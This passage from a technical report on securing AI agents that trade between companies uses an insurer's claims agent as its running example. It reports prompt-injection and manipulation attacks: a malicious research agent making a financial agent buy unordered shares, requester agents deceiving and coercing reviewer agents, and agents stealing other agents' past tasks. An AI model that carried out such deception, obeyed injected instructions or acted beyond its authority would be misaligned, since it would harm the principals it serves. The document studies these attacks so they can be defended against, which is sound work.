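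*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an IETF draft, applies the same method to agent cards. A registry signs the card, and the agent decides which fields to show to each reader. It can hide its skills, extra addresses, technical capabilities, login methods, provider and content types. Every reader sees its name, description, software version, identifier and public key, along with the card's issuer and dates of issue and expiry. Dent Check could therefore show its login methods only to existing customers, which would give an attacker less information to use.

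This privacy disadvantages the client, which could receive a card that hides both the provider and the skills. In the draft's example, one hash covers the whole list of skills, so the agent must reveal all of them or none.

The draft also aims to prevent different services from recognising the same agent, but the agent's identifier is always visible and must stay the same on new cards, so two services could match it by comparing cards. The draft's examples reuse one salt for three fields. A real issuer must not do this, because a reader who learned the salt from one revealed field could use it to test guesses about the others.

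Selectively disclosed cards are much further from adoption than the underlying standard. Nandakumar and Jennings submitted the draft as individuals, and no IETF working group had adopted it. By September 2026 it had expired and a draft with a new name had replaced it. Another draft, IETF's *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (2026), uses salted hashes for records of what agents have done, and adds decoy hashes that make it harder to tell how many fields are hidden.

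### After the data has left

Once the assessor has the medical history, the insurer can ask the firm to delete it but can't check whether the firm kept a copy. If the insurer hosts the photographs itself and sends a link that expires, this prevents later access through the link, but the insurer still can't erase what the firm has already downloaded.

MNC can limit how recipients reuse data, but only inside a system that one party controls. It labels every disclosure with its permitted recipient, purpose and lifetime, and with rules on forwarding and storage. In a test where all the systems released the same text, rewriting the message to remove private details left 99.9 per cent of forbidden later uses possible, while MNC allowed 0.4 per cent. But Xu and colleagues assume that a monitor controls every channel through which the data could pass. The insurer can arrange this for its own agents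 but not for Dent Check's servers, where an instruction to delete the file after 30 days works only if the firm obeys it.

The insurer therefore has to rely on a contract for much of what happens next:

| What the insurer wants | What it can enforce technically | What it needs a contract for |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor does not learn who the claimant is | Removing her name, address and number plate | A ban on trying to identify her |
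| The assessor uses the photographs only for this estimate | Sending only the photographs that the estimate needs | A ban on other uses, such as training a model |
| The assessor does not pass them on | Nothing once it has a copy | A ban on forwarding, or a list of approved subcontractors |
| The assessor deletes them after 30 days | Closing its access to the insurer's copy | A duty to delete, with a right to audit |
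| The insurer hears of any leak | Monitoring its own systems | A duty to report within a fixed time |

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in a shared marketplace map in advance what data will pass between them, check it against their legal duties and agree how they will respond to a leak. A contract also gives an honest firm clear instructions, but it is much less useful against a fraudster who has disappeared. Even an award of damages won't make the claimant's diagnosis private again. The insurer should therefore assume that any recipient of data this sensitive could keep it indefinitely, and should send it only if the job can't be done without it.

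## Requests that cause harmful actions, and checks on authority

In the note attached to the repair estimate, the assessor asked the insurer to release a $4,000 deposit that day. Withholding data does not prevent this kind of request from succeeding. The assessor has no access to the insurer's money, but the claims agent does, so the assessor only has to persuade the agent to pay. In the CONVERSE tests described earlier, attempts to cause a harmful action succeeded about a third of the time.

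### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's text into a form the machine can run. The story comes from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s.

1. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file in which to receive notes for finding errors.
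2. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes.
4. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there. The notes replaced the billing records.

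The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep them separate, so no break-in was needed. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

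Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. (This sense of the word is unrelated to an agent's capability claims.) A customer who wanted notes in a particular file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file. Typing the billing file's name would no longer be enough, because only someone with access to the file could supply a capability for it.

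### An agent as the deputy

An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it has its principal's permissions but also acts on text from other parties. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software security company Semgrep, makes this comparison and recommends capabilities for agents. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel said in Fortune (2026) that "These systems are operating as 'you'". According to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an attacker who steers such an agent may be able to spend the user's money, take over accounts or destroy files.

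Capabilities would stop some of these requests. If the assessor had to supply the authority for any payment it requested, it couldn't obtain the deposit, because it has no authority over the insurer's money. But the insurer sometimes wants its agent to pay when a peer asks, since a genuine repair shop may need a deposit. Unlike the compiler, which wrote its notes wherever the customer told it to, the claims agent has to judge whether a payment serves the insurer, and a peer can influence that judgement with false reasons.

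### An unrequested share purchase

In October 2025, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with two agents communicating over A2A. A user's financial assistant, which could buy shares, passed questions about the markets to a research assistant that the team had made malicious.

The user asked for news about the AI market. Before supplying a news summary, the research assistant sent extra messages in the same session, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The purchase appeared in a developer's log, but in an ordinary chat interface the user would probably have seen only the news. In a second demonstration, the research assistant obtained the user's chat history and the financial assistant's instructions.

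The team did not report how often the attack works and had not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory. The team assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. The attack did not depend on a flaw in A2A, so correcting the protocol would not prevent it. It could work over any protocol that lets agents hold a long conversation.

### The 506 attempts on Moltbook

Agents can often meet hostile text in an open environment. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, between 28 and 31 January 2026. They found injection attempts, which are instructions aimed at AI readers, in 506 of the posts (2.6 per cent). An agent that read 100 of the posts at random would have a more than 90 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

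A single account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, so there were fewer attackers than posts. Nearly all of those 60 were duplicates that asked agents to upvote a post and follow certain accounts. Riegler and Gautam describe manipulation between agents as effective, but they counted attempts and did not measure how many agents complied.

### Persuasion, deception and threats

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance. In three of its five test settings, one agent asked for approval and a second reviewed the request against written rules. The requests concerned a business proposal covered by data-protection law, code with a security flaw, and a research report that had to follow a plan registered in advance. Each contained something that justified rejection.

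The requester was instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, except in control runs, where it received no instruction to use improper influence. For coercion, the requester had tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at risk of financial or reputational harm. The team tested six models as requesters and three as reviewers, and ran each combination 100 times per scenario and instruction.

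A fourth setting comes closest to dealings between companies. Two assistants, each acting for a different user, negotiated a meeting time, and one tried to get the time its user preferred.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, only runs that followed the instruction | Meetings at the preferred time | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
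| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The first two columns of figures cover the three review settings, and the last two cover the meetings. In control runs, the assistant got its preferred time in only 2.7 per cent of negotiations. The coercion negotiations allowed fewer messages, which may have caused more of them to fail.

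Deception was the most effective approach. In the review settings, requesters also made false claims in 57 per cent of the persuasion runs, although their instructions forbade it. In the code reviews, some requesters stated things about the live system that they had no way of knowing, and the reviewer repeated these claims as fact.

Reviewers handled threats much better. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and none gave a threat as the reason for an approval. A company that tests its agent only against crude pressure could therefore badly overestimate how well it resists plausible lies.

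The increases are partly due to persistence. A control run ended with the reviewer's first decision, but a requester told to use influence could keep trying after a rejection. A company can remove this advantage by making the first rejection final or by sending any repeated request to a person. The three reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini) were not the strongest models available, and stronger ones might resist more. Still, a second model that approves the claims agent's payments would give the insurer little protection if it got all its information from the claims agent.

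### Permissions that fit the task

Checks in ordinary software are harder to bypass through persuasion. Reid and colleagues call the software that turns a model's outputs into actions the *harness*. The harness can block an action regardless of what the model has concluded.

The claims agent could pay a stranger $4,000 only because it had access to the whole payment system while handling a repair estimate. The insurer could instead give each task its own permissions. For the estimate, the agent could only send one claim's photographs to one assessor and pay that assessor's $20 fee. If the repair later needed a deposit, a separate task could pay it only to a repair shop on the insurer's own list. The account in the assessor's note isn't on that list, so the harness would block the payment however convincing the explanation was.

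The insurer then has to maintain the list, and an honest shop that isn't on it has to wait. After a hailstorm, when the usual shops are full, this could delay many repairs.

Narrow permissions also can't prevent misuse within their limits. In the earlier example of a false supplier profile, the payment agent did only what its rule allowed, but it relied on a false answer.

### Permissions that shrink at each handover

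When one agent hires another, it can pass on part of its authority and keep the rest. For example, the insurer's permissions might narrow like this:

| Agent | May view | May spend of the insurer's money | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Photographs for all hail claims | $500 per claim | One day |
| Damage-assessment agent | Photographs of one car | $50 on specialist advice | Two hours |
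| Paint agent | Two photographs of one door | Nothing | 20 minutes |

Each agent signs the narrower permission and attaches it to the one it received. A service that receives a request checks all the signatures and allows only the actions that every permission in the chain allows. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the sets of actions that the three permissions allow, the paint agent's authority is:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ *P*₃

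If the damage-assessment agent wrote that the paint agent could spend $5,000, the paint agent could still spend no more than $50. A stricter service would reject the whole chain.

Narrowing prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but it doesn't limit the total. If the damage-assessment agent passed its $50 allowance to ten others, together they could spend $500 unless the service added up their purchases. Narrowing also doesn't restrict the claims agent at the top of the chain, which keeps its full authority while reading the assessor's messages.

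### A limit that fell during the task

A permission can be right when an agent receives it but wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose the insurer lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on hire cars for customers whose own cars are in repair:

1. At 9:00 the agent reads its limit, $20,000, and starts negotiating with a rental company's agent.
2. At 11:00 the finance department cuts the limit to $10,000.
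3. At 15:00 the rental agent offers a block of cars for $16,000. The purchasing agent compares this with the $20,000 figure still in its context and accepts.

The order is $6,000 over the limit because the purchasing agent checked its limit only once. Nobody attacked the system, and the rental agent did nothing wrong. But a dishonest rental agent that knew its customer was about to cut spending could cause the same failure by prolonging the talks and promising a better price if the purchasing agent waited.

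Short-lived permissions reduce the risk. If each permission expired after an hour, the purchasing agent would have had to request a new one by noon at the latest, and would have received the lower limit. It is more reliable for the harness to look up the limit immediately before placing the order. It would then refuse the $16,000 order because it exceeds the $10,000 limit. The lookup takes very little time compared with a model's reply, but if the system that stores the limit is down, the harness has to stop all purchases or risk acting on an old figure.

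Checking at the last moment can still fail if several copies of an agent share a budget. Suppose two copies each try to spend $8,000 from a total of $10,000. If both check the balance before either pays, both find enough money and they spend $16,000 between them. The software therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, so that the second copy finds only $2,000 left.

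The agent should also tell the rental company that any agreement depends on this final check. Otherwise, the agent may accept an offer before the insurer discovers that it has exceeded its limit.

### Approval by a person

Some actions are too costly or too hard to undo for the insurer to leave to an agent and a fixed rule. It could divide them up like this:

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Check |
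|---|---|---|
| Order a second estimate | No, but it costs only $20 | Spending limit |
| Pay a listed repair shop for an approved repair | Often, through a refund | Shop, amount and claim compared with records |
| Pay into a new account | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | A claims handler rings the shop |
| Cancel a customer's policy | Perhaps, but she may be uninsured in the meantime | The customer confirms |
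| Admit fault for a collision | Rarely | A claims handler decides |

Unit 42 recommends requesting approval through a channel that the language model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application or a push notification. But if the assessor's story has misled the claims agent, the agent's request will still describe the $4,000 as a routine deposit. The harness should therefore show the handler facts from the insurer's own records, such as that the insurer has never paid this account and that the claim has no approved repair.

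The biggest difficulty is the number of requests. Suppose the insurer handles 400 hail claims a day and its agent asks for approval five times per claim. At 30 seconds each, the 2,000 approvals would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. A handler who has approved several hundred ordinary requests may also stop reading them. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents.

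Handlers can check each request more carefully if they are asked to approve fewer of them. If the harness asked only about requests that involved a new account or more than $1,000, and these made up 2 per cent of the 2,000 requests, a handler could spend five minutes on each of the 40 and finish in under three and a half hours. But a fraudster who knew the threshold could make several requests for $990, so the harness should add up payments to the same recipient.

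A *cooling-off period*, a fixed delay between a decision and its execution, can help when the handler is busy. The demand in the assessor's note for the deposit "today" is a kind of pressure common in fraud. If the insurer held every first payment to a new account for 24 hours, the handler would have time to ring the shop, and the claims agent couldn't waive the delay. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the payment. It would also delay payments to honest shops that need money for parts, so the insurer might release small payments sooner.

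### Signed mandates for payments

When an agent buys something, the seller and the payment companies can also check its authority. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 as an extension of A2A, uses signed documents called *mandates* for this. The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies that handle the payment check the payment mandate, which covers the payment. These companies include the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details.

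If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls, shows the user the purchase and the payment.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the payment.
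5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and takes the payment.

If the user will be absent, they sign *open* mandates beforehand. These contain the agent's public key and conditions for the purchase, such as the permitted merchants and a maximum price. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for one basket and presents them together with the open ones.

| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
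|---|---|---|
| Contents and price of the basket | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | User, beforehand |
| Closed mandates | User | Agent |
| Receipt for the purchase | Merchant | Merchant |
| Receipt for the payment | Payment processor | Payment processor |

In one variant, the agent's provider signs in the user's place after obtaining consent, so the merchant has to trust that provider.

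The merchant can verify that the mandate refers to the basket it most recently signed. If the user is absent, the merchant can also verify that the purchase meets the conditions in the open checkout mandate and that the agent the user named has signed it. A condition that the merchant's software doesn't recognise counts as failed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the merchant to bring the user back to approve the purchase directly if it can't confirm that the purchase meets the conditions.

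### If someone misled the agent first

None of these checks shows why the agent chose the purchase. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage. How well this works depends on when the deception happens.

Suppose a claims handler has signed open mandates that allow a deposit of up to $1,000 to any of three repair shops. If the assessor deceives the claims agent, the agent may choose the worst of the three or pay too much, but it can't spend more than $1,000 or pay anyone else.

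If the assessor deceives the agent before the handler signs, the limits may not help, because the agent drafts the mandates. The agent could add the fraudster's shop to the list and raise the maximum to $4,000. The trusted surface would show the handler these terms accurately, and she could refuse. If she approved them without noticing the new name, every later check would succeed. The signature would prove that she had approved the terms, but the insurer would lose the money.

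Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested an earlier version of AP2 with a shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked one merchant's product first in all ten runs when its description contained hidden instructions, and in none of the ten runs without them. In six of the ten runs with hidden instructions, the choice clearly conflicted with what the user wanted. The mandates were valid every time. The user still had to approve the basket, but a screen that shows one product and its price doesn't reveal that the agent passed over a better one.

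Ten runs of one task with an older model can't show how often this would happen today, but the weakness isn't specific to AP2. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON 34 security conference, found that none of three payment protocols for agents treated the merchant's product description as text an attacker might control.

A misled agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the previous attempt. But payment companies may reject overlapping mandates and do not have to, so preventing this depends largely on ordinary software in the agent's own system to stop the model from signing twice.

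AP2's mandates can also go out of date. If the finance department cuts the limit after someone has signed a $20,000 mandate, the signed figure doesn't change. The specification recommends the shortest practical expiry time, and one of its samples lasts an hour. It leaves managing longer mandates mainly to the shopping agent. BIAN's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, guidance from a banking standards body, proposes an extra check of the company's current policy instead of a fixed list of approved purchases. This would solve the hire-car problem if the check happened just before payment.

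The insurer can't yet rely on AP2 for everything its agents buy. The specification doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, which the insurer would need if it wanted the assessor's agent to order parts on its behalf. Adoption was also at an early stage in July, when Lumar (2026), a company that tracks standards for agents, found no verified production use by third parties. Google had donated the protocol in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

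### Tasks without a precise scope

All these checks work best when someone can say in advance what the agent should do. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to turn into a condition, but "near the main stage" is not, because the only condition AP2 currently defines for what an agent buys is a list of acceptable product identifiers. The user would have to list the right seats before they went on sale, have someone define a new kind of condition that the merchant's software also supports, or let the agent choose the seats.

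The insurer has the same difficulty if it tells the claims agent to keep a customer mobile while her car is being repaired. She might need a hire car, with hand controls if she uses them, or a few taxis or a train ticket. If the permissions cover only hire cars, the agent can't buy a train ticket even when that would suit her better, but if they cover all travel, a dishonest peer has many more ways to sell something useless.

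The insurer could let the agent research freely but give it no authority to buy. The agent would propose a plan, and the customer or a claims handler would approve it. The harness would then turn the approved plan into narrow permissions, such as one hire car from a named company for five days at up to $60 a day. The approver would review each plan once instead of every purchase, and could judge whether the purchases make sense together.

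If a customer is stranded at the roadside at night, waiting for the office to open to approve a taxi would probably harm her more than overpaying for one. The insurer could therefore let the agent spend up to $150 on transport in such a case without asking anyone.

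## Signed records, blame and reputation

Even with limits on data and money, some bad estimates, leaks and payments will get through, and the insurer has to find out who caused them. Suppose the claims agent hired the damage-assessment agent, which hired the paint agent, and the final estimate is $3,000 too low. The insurer's log contains the photographs it sent and the figure it received, and the assessment firm's log records its dealings with the paint firm. Neither log covers the whole job, and each firm has a reason to blame the other. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. If the logs also use different identifiers for the same job, nobody can match their entries.

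A firm can also change its own log before showing it to anyone. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the record. It then tested whether outsiders would notice changes by having language models and a panel of people read records from five harnesses. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

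### What signed records add

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies sharing an environment agree on common identities and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and that each company sign the record of what its own agents did. To protect the order of entries as well, a log can use a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. In this simplified version, each hash is seven times the previous hash plus the new entry, and the software keeps the remainder after division by 997:

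12 photographs received: 12

3 damaged panels found: 7 × 12 + 3 = 87

$4,100 estimated: 7 × 87 + 4,100 = 4,709, remainder 721

If the assessment firm later changes three panels to five, the last two hashes become 89 and 735. The insurer will notice if it kept the original 721. If nobody outside the firm kept a copy, the firm can recalculate the whole chain and sign it again.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines what such records should achieve for agents. For each action that matters, the record links the agent that acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody can later deny or alter any of these undetected.

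However, as with agent cards, a signature commits a firm to a statement but doesn't make it true. The assessment firm can sign an entry stating that its agent examined all 12 photographs when it opened only two. Storing the entry on a blockchain doesn't prevent this. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends shared ledgers for preserving evidence but notes that a ledger cannot determine whether information is true.

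A firm can also leave an action out of its records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a company whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log passes every signature check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have deleted the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao proves that an agent's own records can never establish that all its actions followed a rule, however well it signs them, because an unlogged violation would leave them unchanged. One confirmed violation is enough to disprove such a claim.

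The remedy is a second record from a writer the agent doesn't control. Zhao cites a result from the *Hearsay* project in which a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. A second record is easier to get in dealings between companies, because the sender and recipient of each message can both keep a signed copy. The insurer's bank also has its own record of payments. But nobody outside the assessment firm sees how its agent arrived at a price.

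The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

### One malicious agent in a chain

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm one agent can do when several pass a task along, then tests whether signed records can identify the harmful agent. The system has no central planner. Each agent does the part it can and sends the rest to another agent of its choice, until one of them returns an answer to the user.

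The researchers used a research system called AgentNet and tasks from HiddenBench, which splits the necessary facts among agents so that none can solve the task alone. Each team had four agents and practised on 20 tasks. They then ran 20 new tasks five times each, with one randomly selected agent acting maliciously. Without an attacker, teams using GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91 per cent of the tasks, and teams using the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B solved 38 per cent.

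The malicious agent didn't always receive the task. These results cover only the runs in which it did:

| What the malicious agent did | Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer | Tasks spoiled | 100% | 100% |
| Told another agent to return a wrong answer | Tasks spoiled | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | Tasks spoiled | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrote the user's task | Tasks spoiled | 100% | 100% |
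| Altered the list of completed work | Tasks spoiled | 43% | 56% |
| Always chose the least capable agent | Running time | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Kept sending the task out and asking for it back | Running time | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Padded the task with extra text | Text read by the models | 7.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Made itself coordinator of all the work | Running time | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
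| Asked one agent for its past tasks | Text obtained | 94% | 55% |
| Asked every agent for its past tasks | Text obtained | 93% | 55% |
| Asked another agent which model it used | Text obtained | 66% | 52% |
| Asked another agent for its instructions | Text obtained | 1% | 33% |

"Tasks spoiled" counts only tasks the team solved without an attacker. The 100 per cent figures are less surprising than they look, because an agent that gives the final answer can always make it wrong. When the malicious agent corrupted only an intermediate result, teams using the stronger model still got the right answer more than half the time.

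The largest increases in text read and time taken came from different attacks on different models. Padding the task made GPT-6.1 Sol read 7.7 times as much text but take only 1.3 times as long. Every agent that later receives the task has to do the extra work, so the attacker can avoid most of it.

The data theft harms the customers whose earlier jobs are in an agent's records more than the firm that runs the agent. Each agent in the test stored records of tasks it had helped to solve and retrieved the most similar ones when planning a new task. The malicious agent simply told another agent to send the retrieved records. The 94 per cent figure measures how closely the stolen text matched the records retrieved for the current task, so it doesn't cover the whole store. An assessment agent that works for several insurers could leak one insurer's claims to another in this way.

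The user would probably not have noticed, because teams using GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 83 to 90 per cent of the tasks during these thefts. The same model almost never revealed its instructions. Laws and colleagues think this is because it was trained to refuse such requests, which suggests that it had no comparable training to protect past tasks.

### The signed trace, step by step

Laws and colleagues designed a signed record that travels with the task, to make agents answerable for what they pass on. Every user and agent has a private key, and everyone can look up the matching public keys.

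1. The user writes a message containing the task, an identifier, a deadline, a list of permitted agents and the first recipient, and signs it.
2. The first agent does its part. It writes a new message with its result, the remaining work, the next recipient, the time, the step number and a hash of the previous message.
3. It signs this message, adds it to the earlier ones and sends the whole chain to the next agent.
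4. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes. It also checks that the sender is on the user's list, that the user's terms are unchanged, that the deadline hasn't passed and that it hasn't already accepted this step. If any check fails, it rejects the task.
5. The last agent signs the answer and returns it to the user with the complete chain.

In the insurer's case, if the signed request covered three doors, the paint firm could no longer claim that the assessment firm had asked about only one. Checking all the signatures takes milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time the models take.

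A malicious agent could still sign two versions of the same step and send them to different agents. If an auditor obtains both versions, the two signatures prove that the agent cheated. An agent could also accept a task and do nothing. Once the deadline passes, the auditor asks every agent for the longest chain it has seen, then blames both the last sender and the agent that should have replied.

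### How the auditor assigns blame

The auditor first repeats the checks on signatures, hashes, deadlines and permitted agents. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol in the tests, then looks for misconduct that broke none of these rules. For each step, the model reads the task the agent received, the work the agent kept, its result and the work it passed on. The model also receives the number of steps and the total time. It has to name the malicious agent and explain its choice.

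Averaged over the 13 attacks, the auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent 98 per cent of the time. Receiving agents detected four kinds of attack while the task was still running: rewriting the task, altering the list of completed work, padding the task and claiming to be the coordinator. But a failed check doesn't show whether the sender sent a bad message or the recipient misreported what arrived, so the auditor blames both. As a result, on average only 83 per cent of the blame fell on the malicious agent.

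For the other nine attacks, the model named one agent. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time on seven of them, 92 per cent when the attacker chose the least capable agent, and 83 per cent when the attacker passed on a false intermediate result. On seven attacks, its accuracy averaged 96 per cent when it was told to find an adversary and 64 per cent when it was told to find the agent that had made a mistake.

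Laws and colleagues didn't measure how often the auditor accuses someone when there is no attack. They put an attacker in every test run and told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and that it must choose one even if none stood out. If the insurer used this auditor on 1,000 jobs and ten involved an attack, the auditor would make about ten correct accusations and 990 false ones.

The auditor is meant to be used only when people suspect something, but honest agents also make mistakes. The Qwen teams failed 62 per cent of their tasks with no attacker present, and an auditor that had to name a culprit would have accused an honest agent for each of those failures. Before the insurer could use it in a real dispute, the auditor would need the option of blaming nobody, and someone would have to test how reliably it used that option.

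The design also assumes that malicious agents don't work together. If one fraudster runs both the assessment agent and the paint agent, the two can agree on a false account of the steps between them before an honest agent sees the chain. They can also exchange data outside the chain. The test also didn't include attackers that adapted to the auditor, for example by adding text meant to make its model blame another agent.

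### What the trace gives away

Every agent receives the whole chain, including parts it doesn't need. The paint agent would see the insurer's original request, the assessment agent's results and the list of permitted agents, which could reveal the insurer's other suppliers. If an agent had been tricked into sending its past tasks, every later agent and the auditor would receive that text too.

The companies could instead put salted hashes in the shared chain and leave the full messages with only the sender and recipient. In a dispute, they would give the messages to the auditor to check against the hashes. But the auditor couldn't use its model to look for suspicious behaviour until then, and a guilty firm might claim to have lost its copy. The contract should therefore require the firms to keep the messages. For independent logs, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle the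 claim and limiting who can read them and for how long.

Even a perfect record doesn't undo the harm. Nine of the 13 attacks were discovered only after the task had ended, when a real victim might already have lost money or medical records. The insurer can use the evidence to seek compensation and decide whether to hire the firm again.

### Scoring past conduct

Blaming two agents at once becomes more useful as cases accumulate. If Dent Check has disputes with six different partners, Dent Check is probably at fault. A *reputation system* collects this evidence, along with customers' ratings, so clients can learn from each other's experience.

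A single overall score can mislead. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of two agents competing for a security audit. One has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate. The other is the better choice because it has completed 30 security audits that human experts checked, with 85 per cent success. The insurer should likewise keep separate scores for hail dents and bent frames, and give more weight to final repair bills than to customers' impressions.

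ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, is the largest public system and shows how badly ratings can work without such checks. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 to 15 per cent of the registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

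The standard's basic summary is an average of all the ratings a client selects, and it sets almost no limit on a rating's size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 helps only somewhat. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, the number of extra perfect ratings it needs to reach a target *t* is:

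*n* × (*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*)

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 therefore needs two more ratings to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the typical agent needed only one more, which cost less than six cents.

At least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The standard stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can create another account. Xiong and colleagues traced which accounts had received their first money from the same source, and flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as probably coordinated. Some honest reviewers may also share a source, so these figures could be too high. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, 15.8 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum had no ratings left, compared with 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base.

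### Many identities and fresh starts

These reviewers are an example of a *Sybil attack*, in which one party pretends to be many. Software makes it easy to create the extra identities. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. A fraudster can use extra identities to praise its own agent or give a competitor bad ratings. It can also abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new name.

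Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, tying each rating to a payment and limiting each principal's influence. Payments alone aren't enough, because a fraudster can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, address this by counting only payments connected to businesses that the client already uses. Suppose the insurer has paid a repair shop $100. Another insurer has paid the same shop $60 and has paid Dent Check $40. In the simplest version, this connection adds the smallest of the three amounts to Dent Check's rating:

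min($100, $60, $40) = $40

A fraudster has to spend real money at a shop it doesn't own to fake such a connection. Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million. With their most accurate method, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost about 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard recommendation method.

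The rating predicts which provider a buyer will choose next, not how well that provider works. The protection also fails if the fraudster owns one of the businesses the insurer already uses. An honest assessor with no connection to the insurer's suppliers gets no rating.

Ratings also lose information when agents pass them on. Reid and colleagues note that language models summarising other agents' reports tend to give praise too much weight. They know of no system in use that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for this bias.

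### When betrayal pays

An agent can also earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes sellers who behave well in many small sales and cheat in a few large ones, and sellers who use up their reputation in a final fraud before leaving.

The administrators of Evolution, an illegal online market, did this on a large scale. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) recounts that Evolution was the largest market of its kind and known for its professionalism when they took the money in users' accounts and shut it down. Traders took two or three days to start realising what had happened. Honest sellers lost their ratings and had to register elsewhere.

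Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice as a comparison between the gain from one fraud and the value of a good name. In a simplified version, fraud pays if:

gain > lost future profit + cost of a new identity + lost deposit

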